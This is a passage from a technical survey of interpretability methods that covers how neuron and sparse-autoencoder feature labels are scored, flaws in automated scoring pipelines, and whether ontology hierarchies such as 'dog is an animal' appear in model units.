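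The raters also made mistakes. On five neurons with clear concepts, they gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard. Raters with that error rate would mark about 9 of the lizards and 129 of the other images, so only 6% of their marks would be right. A second rater helps, but less than one might expect. If the concept has a prior probability $\pi$ of being present and each rater errs independently with probability $\eta$, then after two yes answers

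$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^2}{\pi(1-\eta)^2 + (1-\pi)\eta^2}$$

With $\eta = 0.13$, this is only 31% when $\pi = 0.01$, but 98% when $\pi = 0.5$. Oikarinen and colleagues took $\pi$ for each image from SigLIP, which cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The result therefore depends partly on SigLIP as well as on the human raters. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is false if they tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a newt for a lizard.

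With two raters and 90 images per label, each label cost $0.72 to check. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each classifier, allowing each method one concept or description per neuron. The first two columns of results use the same low prior for every image, and the last averages these results with those that use SigLIP's priors:

| Method | How it picks a label | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
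|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits the neuron's activations with concepts from a list | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Compares activations with an image-text model's concept scores | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on the neuron | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Picks the image class that the neuron separates best | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
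| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the strongest images | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

All of these correlations are low. The winning method learned from SigLIP's labels, so SigLIP's priors could have favoured it, but it also led without them. However, its lead over Describe-and-Dissect on ResNet-50 was only 0.02, and each score had a standard error of just over 0.01.

The result is mildly encouraging for ontologies, because a method restricted to a fixed list of concepts did better than language models that could write anything. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did better because it fits the whole range of activations, while the language models used the strongest ones and produced labels that were too narrow. Choosing from a list isn't enough by itself, since INVERT also does that.

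The estimates for single neurons are rough. In the first version of the study, the expected average error was 12% to 16% of a label's true correlation. In the later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), it was 20% to 25%, even with three raters and 180 images per neuron. The estimates are accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, but a program shouldn't reject a label because its estimated correlation is 0.18 instead of 0.22.

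### Reading a label as a strict claim

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that fits it and on no other. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions, those with explanation scores of at least 0.8.

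The researchers tested each claim in both directions. In one test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them. In the other, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

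Only 64% of the phrases that fit a description activated its neuron (precision), and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fit its description (recall). These terms are the reverse of those used for neurons that predict concepts, because the paper treats the description as a prediction about the neuron. The F1 was 0.56, against zero for randomly paired neurons and descriptions. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

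Among these 300 neurons, the explanation score was no guide to which descriptions would pass. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. The paper gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation score used five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The description is wrong about "2001", but that matters only if one of the random excerpts contains it. If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance is

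$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

and the wrong description can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time. A test that deliberately includes sentences with "2001" catches the error at once.

The standard is harsh in counting any activation above zero. A neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and barely to a few other words fails as badly as one that responds strongly to both. A higher threshold might have raised the share of activating phrases that fit, but it could not have increased the share of fitting phrases that activate the neuron.

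The researchers also used interchange interventions to test whether the described neurons had the expected effect. They took descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places, which together covered 80,000 neurons, and built tasks that depend on each concept, such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. In the capital task, copying the neurons' activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another should have made the model name the first country's capital. On most tasks, with the exception of those about numbers, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random neurons.

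Neurons chosen by how well their activations tracked the concept's words did far better, which favours searching for neurons directly over going through written descriptions, at least for GPT-2 XL. In the first layer, the best 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron gave the expected answer. That finding does not hold for language models in general, since Arora and colleagues switched answers in Llama 3.1 8B with one "say a capital" neuron in 2026.

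Some of the descriptions were too vague to test. More than 30% of those for GPT-2 XL contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include cheese. Others name a broad category, then a narrower one after "specifically", without making clear whether the rest of the broad category counts. The paper suggests using a formal language instead. An ontology is a reasonable compromise because each entry has a definition and a list of the entries below it, so two people checking "pizza" can look up whether calzone belongs.

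### Scores that can't tell a concept from its neighbours

Some scores would give misleading results even if every human judgement were correct. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two simple tests of a score. The missing labels test starts with the right concept for a neuron and randomly removes half of its positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.001 more than 90% of the time. The tests used neurons and probes from both image and language models.

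A separate test used neurons with a known role, such as the output neurons of a classifier. It measured how consistently each score ranked correct pairs of neuron and label above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. These are the results for some common scores:

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Ranking of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on random inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
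| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in averages | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| AP | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Share of activating inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Most crowdsourced studies measure the share of activating inputs that fit the label, which never falls when the label becomes too broad. For example, both "animal" and "thing" fit every input that activates a dog neuron. Bills and colleagues mixed strongly activating inputs with random ones, which causes much the same problem because any broad label will fit half of the sample.

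When a concept is rare, AUROC barely penalizes a label that is too narrow. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sentences are about dogs, 5 of them about poodles, and a neuron ranks all ten above everything else, in random order. With the correct label, "dog", both AUROC and AP are 1. With the label "poodle", the other five dog sentences become negatives, but they are only 5 of 9,995 negatives, so AUROC falls by just 0.00025. AP falls to about 0.61, because half of the top ten sentences are now negatives.

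So AP is a better choice than AUROC for rare concepts, but the table also shows reasons not to rely on it alone. In theory, AP fails the extra labels test when half of all inputs are positive, because doubling the labels then makes every input positive and every ranking perfect. It also did poorly at ranking correct pairs, perhaps because its chance level differs between concepts. A program that picks neurons by AP should therefore check its final matches with F1 or correlation on ordinary text. The researchers got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real parent categories, so the extra labels test carries over well to an ontology.

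When a sentence generated for another entry mentions a dog and nobody notices, that sentence is also missing a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that such missing labels make scores based on generated inputs favour neuron labels that are too narrow.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Descriptions can also score well on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then judged the descriptions in a test called fuzzing, where some tokens in a text are marked and the judge decides whether they match the description. The judge should accept the marks on tokens that activate the feature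 and reject the rest.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones fairly well. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual vector in the trained model with fresh random noise. The scores dropped almost to chance, which shows that the test measures something.

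The automated score probably measures, in large part, how consistently features respond to particular tokens, and features can do this even in an untrained model. For example, "the word 'dog'" can accurately describe a feature in a random network.

A simple measure did separate the two kinds of network. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token type $t$, its entropy is

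$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues don't treat entropy as a direct measure of abstraction, and a feature active on unrelated words would also have high entropy. Low entropy is still a warning sign that is easy to compute, since a feature matched to "dog" with an entropy near 0 is probably just detecting the word.

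The experiment used SAE features, and the results for neurons could differ, but the same control is easy to run on a neuron search. If a program finds matches for 3,000 entries in a trained model and 2,000 in a random copy, most of the matches don't depend on anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores fail to show that SAEs find anything more in trained models than in random ones, but they don't rule out that SAEs do.

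### Rules that never read the label

Judges can also get high scores because of how a program builds the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could pass common tests without using the description or even the text. Chen also cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), who found that the settings of the scoring pipeline changed scores more than the type of SAE did, and that fuzzing was the least stable. But changing the settings can't expose a flaw present under all of them.

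The main test used 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The runs came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features and their descriptions. In a typical run, a judge sees 20 short texts that activate a feature and 5 that don't, each with some tokens marked. In the activating texts, the program marks every token with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In the others, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which it calculates from how many tokens are active at all in the activating texts. More tokens are active than reach the 30% threshold, so the non-activating texts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the activating texts.

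Chen's rule accepts a text if its number of marks differs from the fixed number for non-activating texts. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts that a judge accepts and the share of the others that it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. These are invented runs for one feature:

| Text | Activates the feature? | Marks | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the **snow** fell on Oslo" | Yes | 1 | Accept |
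| "**frost** on the window" | Yes | 1 | Accept |
| "she **paid** the **bill** in cash" | No | 2 | Reject |
| "**turn** left at the **bank**" | No | 2 | Reject |

The rule is right every time and uses no information about what the feature means. On the real runs it reached 0.969, while the language models that were given the descriptions reached 0.838.

The rule needs the fixed number of marks, which a judge doesn't normally have. Chen therefore tried a version that uses only the marks within a run and accepts any text with fewer than the largest number. It reached 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a small set of 27 runs for Gemma 2. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the published code, which reproduced the stored order of the texts in every run.

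Other pipelines had similar flaws. Current versions of delphi, a popular scoring tool, mark the same position in every non-activating text, and a rule that checks only this position reached 0.978. In the data from Bills and colleagues, the five excerpts with the strongest activations come first in each file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations over 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from its own descriptions reached 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, so it could not have used it, but the comparison shows that a rule can exceed 0.160 without any description of the neuron.

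A judge doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to it. One of the two language models in the stored runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, which suggests that it may have used position. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was under 4 points and could be due to chance. Neither model's answers followed the number of marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that both kinds of text had the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of the simple rules fell to chance, while Llama's changed by 0.001.

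Chen then tested whether a judge can use a description to predict activations when no shortcut is available. The texts were 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. A commercial model called Jev predicted each token's activation from the description. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations. When Chen gave each feature another feature's description, the correlation dropped to 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with the mismatched ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, even if the usual scores are a poor measure of how much.

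Chen proposes a standard that combines both controls. If $e$ is the real description, $\tilde{e}$ a shuffled one, and $S$ the best score of any rule that reads neither the description nor the text, then a score is evidence about the description only when

$$\text{score}(e) > S \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S$$

Many published scores would fail this standard, but the rankings based on them may still be right. If the score of every feature or SAE is inflated by the same amount, the order stays the same. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on the old texts had a correlation of 0.73 with its ranking on the new ones. In one published comparison of two SAEs, equalising the marks changed the gap between them by a negligible 0.004. The ranking test was weak, though. When Chen planted a shortcut in half of the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts. Nobody has shown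 that the published rankings are wrong, but this test would probably have missed it if they were.

### A checking protocol

These studies suggest a fairly simple procedure for checking a neuron's match to an ontology entry:

1. Write down the entry's definition, the entries below it and the activation threshold before anyone reads the texts.
2. Draw excerpts at random from each of several activation levels, including zero, and cut them so that the active token can be anywhere.
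3. Have two people judge independently whether the entry applies to each excerpt, without seeing the activations.
4. Score the match again with the label of a random entry and with the label of a sibling.
5. Repeat the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights.
6. Find the best score that a rule can get from facts such as the length of the excerpt, its source and the position of the active token, and report it next to the neuron's.

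Step 2 matters most. Suppose a program runs a model on a million excerpts, a neuron is active on 10,000 of them, and people read 100 from each of these groups:

| Group | Excerpts | Share about dogs | Estimated dog excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Weakly active | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |
| Inactive, but a cheap classifier suggests dogs | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Inactive, and the classifier suggests nothing | 988,000 | 0% | 0 to 30,000 |

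Checking only the strongest excerpts would give a precision of 90%. Counting every activation lowers it to 27%, because most activations are weak. Recall is harder to estimate, because finding no dogs in 100 excerpts from the last group is still compatible with dogs in about 3% of the group's 988,000 excerpts, or nearly 30,000. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 82%. Reading more excerpts from that group would narrow the range, as would using a classifier that people have already tested on dog texts.

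The excerpts also need the special token that normally marks the start of a text. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored texts, their typical correlation with the published activations was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it. A program that leaves the token out may be testing the labels against activations that the model doesn't normally produce.

In step 3, the raters' raw agreement can look better than it is. If each says yes to 10% of the excerpts, they will agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

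$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A low kappa may mean that the raters are careless, which a few excerpts with known answers would reveal, or that the definition is too vague for anyone to apply.

The sibling label in step 4 is a harder test than a random label, just as sibling sentences make harder negatives. Bills and colleagues used another baseline that is useful for word detectors, a table of the neuron's average activation on each token. If the table predicts the neuron's activations as well as the ontology entry does, the neuron may be responding to particular words, and the comparison provides no evidence that it responds to anything more.

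People can check a random sample of matches instead of every one. At the crowdsourcing study's price of $0.72 per label, checking 400 matches would cost $288 and estimate the share of labels that people confirm to within about 5 percentage points. Covering all 82,115 of WordNet's noun synsets would cost about $59,000, and probably more for text, which takes longer to read than images. The sample wouldn't identify the bad labels among the unchecked matches, so anyone relying on a particular match would still need to check it.

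## Whether the ontology's hierarchy survives in the neurons

A program may find good units for "dog" and for "animal" without showing whether those units reflect the ontology's statement that every dog is an animal. One test is whether the two concepts share neurons. A much stricter test is whether the "animal" unit is active on every text that activates the "dog" unit. Studies that used the first test got very different results from studies that used the second.

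### Shared neurons

Fedzechkina and colleagues looked for shared neurons in Pythia 12B, using their ten everyday categories with four members each. For every category and member, they took the neurons with an AP above 0.5 as experts. They then found the experts that all four members have in common and computed the percentage that are also experts for the category:

$$\frac{\left|E(\text{category}) \cap \bigcap_{i=1}^{4} E(\text{member}_i)\right|}{\left|\bigcap_{i=1}^{4} E(\text{member}_i)\right|} \times 100$$

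where $E(c)$ is the set of experts for concept $c$. They repeated the calculation with two kinds of wrong members. One baseline pairs "animal" with a random mix such as "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red", and the other pairs it with the four members of a randomly chosen category, such as clothes. These are half of the results:

| Category | Correct members | Random mix | Random category's members |
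|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 75.8% | 9.2% | 12.7% |
| Vehicle | 73.6% | 6.1% | 14.6% |
| Colour | 54.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Animal | 42.5% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| Occupation | 32.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

All ten categories scored far above both baselines, so the model's neurons reflect the categories in some way. The true gap is slightly larger, because the random draws sometimes included correct members, which raised the baselines.

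A score below 100% isn't necessarily a failure. The four animals (cat, dog, cheetah and horse) are all four-legged mammals. A neuron for four-legged mammals would be an expert for each of them, but it shouldn't be one for "animal", which also covers fish and wasps. The four sports (golf, racing, gymnastics and swimming) have little in common except being sports, which may be why "sport" scores so much higher than "animal". "Occupation" may score low because doctors and musicians are people who have occupations, so sentences about either one activate neurons for people, which sentences about occupations don't have to activate.

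The low AP threshold suits this test because a strict one would remove the general neurons that "dog" and "animal" ought to share. Suppose the 1,000 negatives for "dog" come equally from the other 49 concepts in the list. About 82 of them are then about cats, cheetahs, horses or animals in general. A neuron that is equally active on every animal sentence and on nothing else has a precision of 400/482, or 83%, so it counts as a dog expert at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

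The smaller models gave broadly similar results, but their percentages are less reliable. In the 70-million-parameter model, "animal" scored 100% and "occupation" scored 14.29%, or one in seven, which suggests that some of the shared sets contained only a few neurons.

Overlap also tracks human judgements of similarity. Fedzechkina and colleagues measured the overlap $J$ between two words' expert sets for 1,000 word pairs that people had rated. In Pythia 12B, the rank correlation between $J$ and the ratings was 0.79, close to the 0.84 agreement between people. The similarity between the words' last-layer embeddings never correlated with the ratings above 0.25.

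But overlap is the same in either order, so it can't show that "animal" is a broader concept than "dog". Members of a category also overlapped more with each other than with the category itself. For example, "motorcycle" shares more experts with "bicycle" than with "vehicle", so a program that picked each concept's parent by highest overlap would wrongly classify "motorcycle" as a kind of "bicycle".

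The neurons that the four animals share may reflect a topic instead of a category. The baselines "jacket" and "liver" can't rule this out because they have little to do with animals. "Zoo" and "veterinarian" are related to animals without being animals, so if the shared neurons also serve "zoo", they reflect a topic. Fedzechkina and colleagues also did not activate the shared neurons to see what the model would write, because the result depends on how many neurons are activated. The MIOE benchmark included interventions on Qwen3-8B, and its swaps worked less well for "subclass of" than for "instance of".

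### From examples to units and back

To ask about direction, one has to look at which texts activate each unit. Zhang and colleagues use formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that builds hierarchies from tables of objects and their attributes. Here the objects are texts and the attributes are units. Let $N_i$ be the set of texts on which unit $i$ is active. Two maps connect the texts and the units:

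$$f(A) = \{\, i : A \subseteq N_i \,\}, \qquad g(M) = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

The first takes a set of texts $A$ and returns the units that are active on all of them. The second takes a set of units $M$ and returns the texts on which they are all active. This is an invented table with four texts and three units:

| Text about | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | active | active | active |
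| A wolf | active | active | |
| A cat | active | | active |
| A car | | | |

The concept "canine" applies to the dog and wolf texts. Units 1 and 2 are active on both, so $f$ returns $\{1, 2\}$. Only the dog and wolf texts activate both units, so $g$ recovers "canine". The concept "undomesticated or feline" applies to the wolf and cat texts. Only unit 1 is active on both, so $g$ returns the dog, wolf and cat texts. The result is the broader concept "animal", because no combination of these units distinguishes the two concepts.

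Five sets of texts survive the round trip, each with its own set of units:

| Texts | Units active on all of them | Possible name |
|---|---|---|
| All four | None | Anything |
| Dog, wolf, cat | 1 | Animal |
| Dog, wolf | 1, 2 | Canine |
| Dog, cat | 1, 3 | Pet |
| Dog | 1, 2, 3 | Dog |

These pairs, ordered by inclusion, form a concept lattice, which works like a hierarchy where an entry can have several parents. "Dog" sits below both "canine" and "pet", much as WordNet places it below both "canine" and "domestic animal". Each step down the lattice has fewer texts and more units, so in a perfect model every "animal" unit would also be active on dogs, along with some more specific units. "Car" has no place of its own because no unit responds to it.

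Real units miss some examples, so the exact version fails. If ten units each miss a different random 10% of a concept's texts, only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the texts activate all ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a unit as covering a concept if it is active on at least 70% of the examples. Among these units, they pick the one active on the fewest texts overall. If "dog" and "animal" both have such a unit, the program can check whether at least 70% of the texts that activate the "dog" unit also activate the "animal" unit.

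### What happened to nested concepts in Gemma 2

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from 2024. They used SAE features as the units and 168,964 single tokens of English letters as the texts, each shown after two lines of examples for the task of naming a word's first letter. Most of the concepts concern spelling, such as "starts with s". Spelling suits this test because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", whereas people can disagree about whether a sentence on kennels is about dogs.

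Even single letters matched poorly. The letter's unit matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter, where a match means that at least 70% of the unit's tokens started with the letter. The most common outcome was a unit that covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times too large. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and units generally favoured tokens with the letter in second place. The units seem to represent something like "this letter is near the start". The model does encode the first letter, since a linear probe on the same layer identified it with 95.8% accuracy.

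The researchers then tested 1,628 concepts, including two- and three-letter beginnings and 16 lists of words such as weekdays and months. These contain 1,614 pairs in which one concept includes the other, or 58,104 pairs across the 36 SAEs. Only 0.8% of the pairs kept their order, with the narrower concept's unit inside the broader one's:

| Pair | Nested | Same unit for both | Neither inside the other | No usable unit for the broader concept |
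|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| "st" in "s" and similar | 0.3% | 38.2% | 26.8% | 34.3% |
| Random part of a letter | 0.1% | 64.1% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Weekdays in "time" and similar | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random part of such a group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

In the few remaining cases, the order was reversed. The random rows are controls. A random tenth of the "s" tokens has no meaning of its own, so it normally gets the same unit as "s" and almost never ends up outside it. Beginnings such as "tw" ended up outside the unit for their letter far more often. In one SAE, the unit for "w" covered "tw" and was smaller than the unit for "t", so "tw" went under "w" instead of "t".

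The weekday row matters most for an ontology because it concerns meaning. The word lists often had their own units, but these were usually not inside the group's unit. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only 11 pairs of list and group, and the "time" group is just several of the lists combined.

Zhang and colleagues mapped each concept to its unit, then mapped the unit back to the smallest concept that contained at least 70% of the unit's tokens. This failed even more often, with only 0.3% of concepts mapping back to themselves. Another 37.5% mapped back to a broader concept, and none to a narrower one. Many of the failures occurred because concepts shared a unit. If "wa" and "w" have the same unit, that unit can map back to only one of them. Letters did better than most, at 6%, and in the best cases about half of an SAE's letters mapped back to themselves.

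Starting from the units gave a more encouraging result. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest other unit that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, called its upper unit. They tested whether the upper unit stood for a hypernym, a broader term such as "animal" for "dog". The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a short rule for each unit and applied it to new tokens. A pair passed if the upper unit's rule accepted the lower unit's tokens and the lower unit's rule rejected the upper unit's other tokens. Of 40 pairs whose upper unit was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% passed. For example, the units for Reuters and CNN were both under a unit for news media.

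With 40 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, and it applies only to the minority of pairs whose upper unit was active on no more than 10% of tokens. In the other 87% or so, the upper unit was active more often, and only 3% of the sampled pairs passed. At these rates, no more than about 12% of all the pairs would be true hypernym pairs. A program could still use the pairs with less active upper units to suggest links that an ontology lacks. It would have to decide what kind of link each one is, because an ontology would list Reuters as an instance of a news agency and not as a class.

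Some categories appeared only where two units were active together. One unit responded to names from the ancient world, such as "Hadrian" and "Pompeii", and another to words for outdated things, such as "archaic" and "vintage". Both were active on "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". Of 120 pairs of units that were active together unusually often, 31% had an overlap that a short rule described well. An ontology entry that is the overlap of its two parents could be represented the same way.

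### Why both results can be right

Sharing neurons is a much weaker requirement than nesting, and the same neurons can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose neuron P is active on all texts about animals and no others, while neuron Q is active on 100 texts about dogs and 60 about leashes and kennels that mention no animal. Both are experts for "dog", and P is also an expert for "animal". The two concepts share a neuron, as Fedzechkina and colleagues would expect. Zhang and colleagues would compare P with Q, the dog neuron that is active on fewer texts. Only 100 of the 160 texts that activate Q also activate P, or 62.5%, so they would conclude that "dog" is not nested in "animal".

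When the broader concept had a unit, that unit was active on most of the narrower concept's examples in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. An "animal" unit, for example, usually responds to dogs. The nesting fails at the narrower concept, which either has no unit of its own or has one that also responds to other things.

The studies also differ in nearly everything else. Fedzechkina and colleagues used whole sentences, everyday nouns and large sets of the model's own units, while Zhang and colleagues used single tokens, concepts mostly about spelling, and one SAE feature per concept. Nobody has run the nesting test on feed-forward neurons with a real ontology. That test would use the same mathematics, with sentences taken from the ontology's entries.

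The mapping's purpose determines which requirement matters. Finding texts about animals only requires the "animal" unit to be active on texts about dogs, cats and fish. Reading the hierarchy off the units without labels requires nesting. The program can check both requirements for every link in the ontology, then repeat the checks with the link reversed and with a random part of the parent in place of the child.

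### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a unit for a broad concept can stay inactive on some examples of that concept because a unit for a narrower concept is active instead. For example, an SAE might have a "dog" feature that is active on most dogs but not on corgis, which activate a "corgi" feature instead. The "dog" feature would look right on most examples, but the activations would not follow the ontology's rule that every corgi is a dog.

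Sparsity explains why SAEs learn this. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe the model's representation of "corgi" as a sum of a "dog" direction and a direction for what sets corgis apart from other dogs. Suppose these directions are perpendicular and each has length 1. An SAE can rebuild the sum with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. It can also use one feature that points along the sum,

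$$\frac{d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{corgi}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but training penalises the total strength, so it favours the single feature. The "dog" feature then has to be inactive on corgis, or the SAE would count "dog" twice. In a Top-K SAE, the single feature also frees one of the $k$ places for something else.

Zhang and colleagues found that in one SAE, the unit for "starts with s" missed 682 of the test tokens that start with "s", and another unit fired in its place on 306 of them. That second unit responded to the letters "st" anywhere, including in "estanding" and "isStatic". 44% of its tokens start with something other than "s", so it isn't a narrower version of "starts with s". None of the 7,067 units that fired in place of a letter's unit was nested inside that letter's unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude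 that absorption is usually an overlap between two of the model's own categories rather than a child concept replacing its parent.

How often absorption happens depends on how sparse the SAE is. In the largest Top-K SAEs, it affected 22% to 32% of a letter's tokens when 20 to 40 features were active, and at most 2.4% when 160 or more were. In very dense SAEs, however, the main unit for a letter is active too broadly. With 640 active features, it was almost always active when a narrower unit was, but it was also active on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters. High inclusion, like high coverage, means little when a unit is active on nearly everything.

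Absorption, where the unit for a general concept is inactive on a child concept that has its own unit, may affect neurons less because language models aren't normally trained with a sparsity penalty on their neurons. A program should still check each child separately, which is easy because the ontology lists them. Suppose the "animal" unit is active on 95% of cat texts, 94% of horse texts, 93% of cheetah texts and 20% of dog texts. The average of 75.5% looks like a mediocre match, but the separate figures suggest a good match with one child missing. The program could then record the "animal" unit together with whichever unit is active on dog texts instead.

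### What a learned hierarchy should satisfy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of SAE features and a way to measure each. They worked with images, but the requirements carry over to text:

| Requirement | What it demands | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature stands for something people can recognise | Similarity among the images that activate the feature |
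| Abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent belong together | Similarity between the children's typical images |
| Activation implication | An active child comes with an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strongly active as the child | Share of images where this holds, when both are active |
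| Frequent refinement | An active parent often comes with an active child | How often any child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | The parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child | Rank correlation, when at least one child is active |

Activation implication is the essential condition for an ontology because it corresponds directly to "every dog is an animal". Frequent refinement depends partly on how complete the list of children is. Activation dominance is more of a preference. Grandien and colleagues show this with a feature for eggs, since an image can clearly contain an egg without making it clear that the egg came from a chicken.

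The measures were applied to six types of SAE, trained on the outputs of three image encoders. For five of the types, the hierarchy was built after training by linking features whose activations implied one another, so good scores on activation implication partly reflect how the hierarchy was built. An ordinary Top-K SAE gave sensible groups. About a third of its features fitted into the hierarchy, with children mostly more specific than their parents and similar to one another. But the hierarchies were shallow. Only one type, which is trained at several levels of sparsity at once, regularly went beyond two levels when trained on the encoder CLIP. About a third of the features in its hierarchy were at the third level or deeper.

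Absorption was the main problem, and it took two forms. In the "hard" form, the parent is inactive when the child is active. In the "soft" form, both are active, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. For example, a "dog" feature might have an activation of 5 on a dog whose breed is unclear and only 2 on an obvious corgi. A test that checks only whether the parent is active would miss this, and a threshold of 3 would turn it into the hard form.

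Muchane and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building the hierarchy into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 narrower features, and one of these can be active only if the general feature is. They trained the SAE on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles, and report that it learned meaningful hierarchies. Their main example is a "marriage" feature with narrower features for divorce, engagement and marriage. A divorce isn't a kind of marriage, so this is a good grouping by topic but not by the "is a" relation.

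Grandien and colleagues included the same design in their comparison. It ensures that a child is active only when its parent is, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no clear meaning. This shows that forcing activations into a hierarchy doesn't by itself make the hierarchy meaningful, though the result is for images and so doesn't refute the findings on text.

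The requirements don't separate "is a" from looser relations either. Grandien and colleagues intend this, since they accept "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis". In one learned hierarchy, roosters, hens and eggs come under chickens, and both chickens and angels come under birds. In another, swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables come under "pool". The researchers attribute that grouping to CLIP's training on captioned images, where the same word describes quite different things. This is the homograph problem again, at the level of the parent concept. A program that checks links against WordNet would catch it, because WordNet puts the two senses of "pool" in different synsets with different parents.

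### SAE features and existing ontology alignments

Equivalence is another relation that might survive. Two ontologies often contain the same concept under different names, and experts have compiled lists of such pairs, called alignments. If SAE features capture concepts, equivalent entries should activate similar features.

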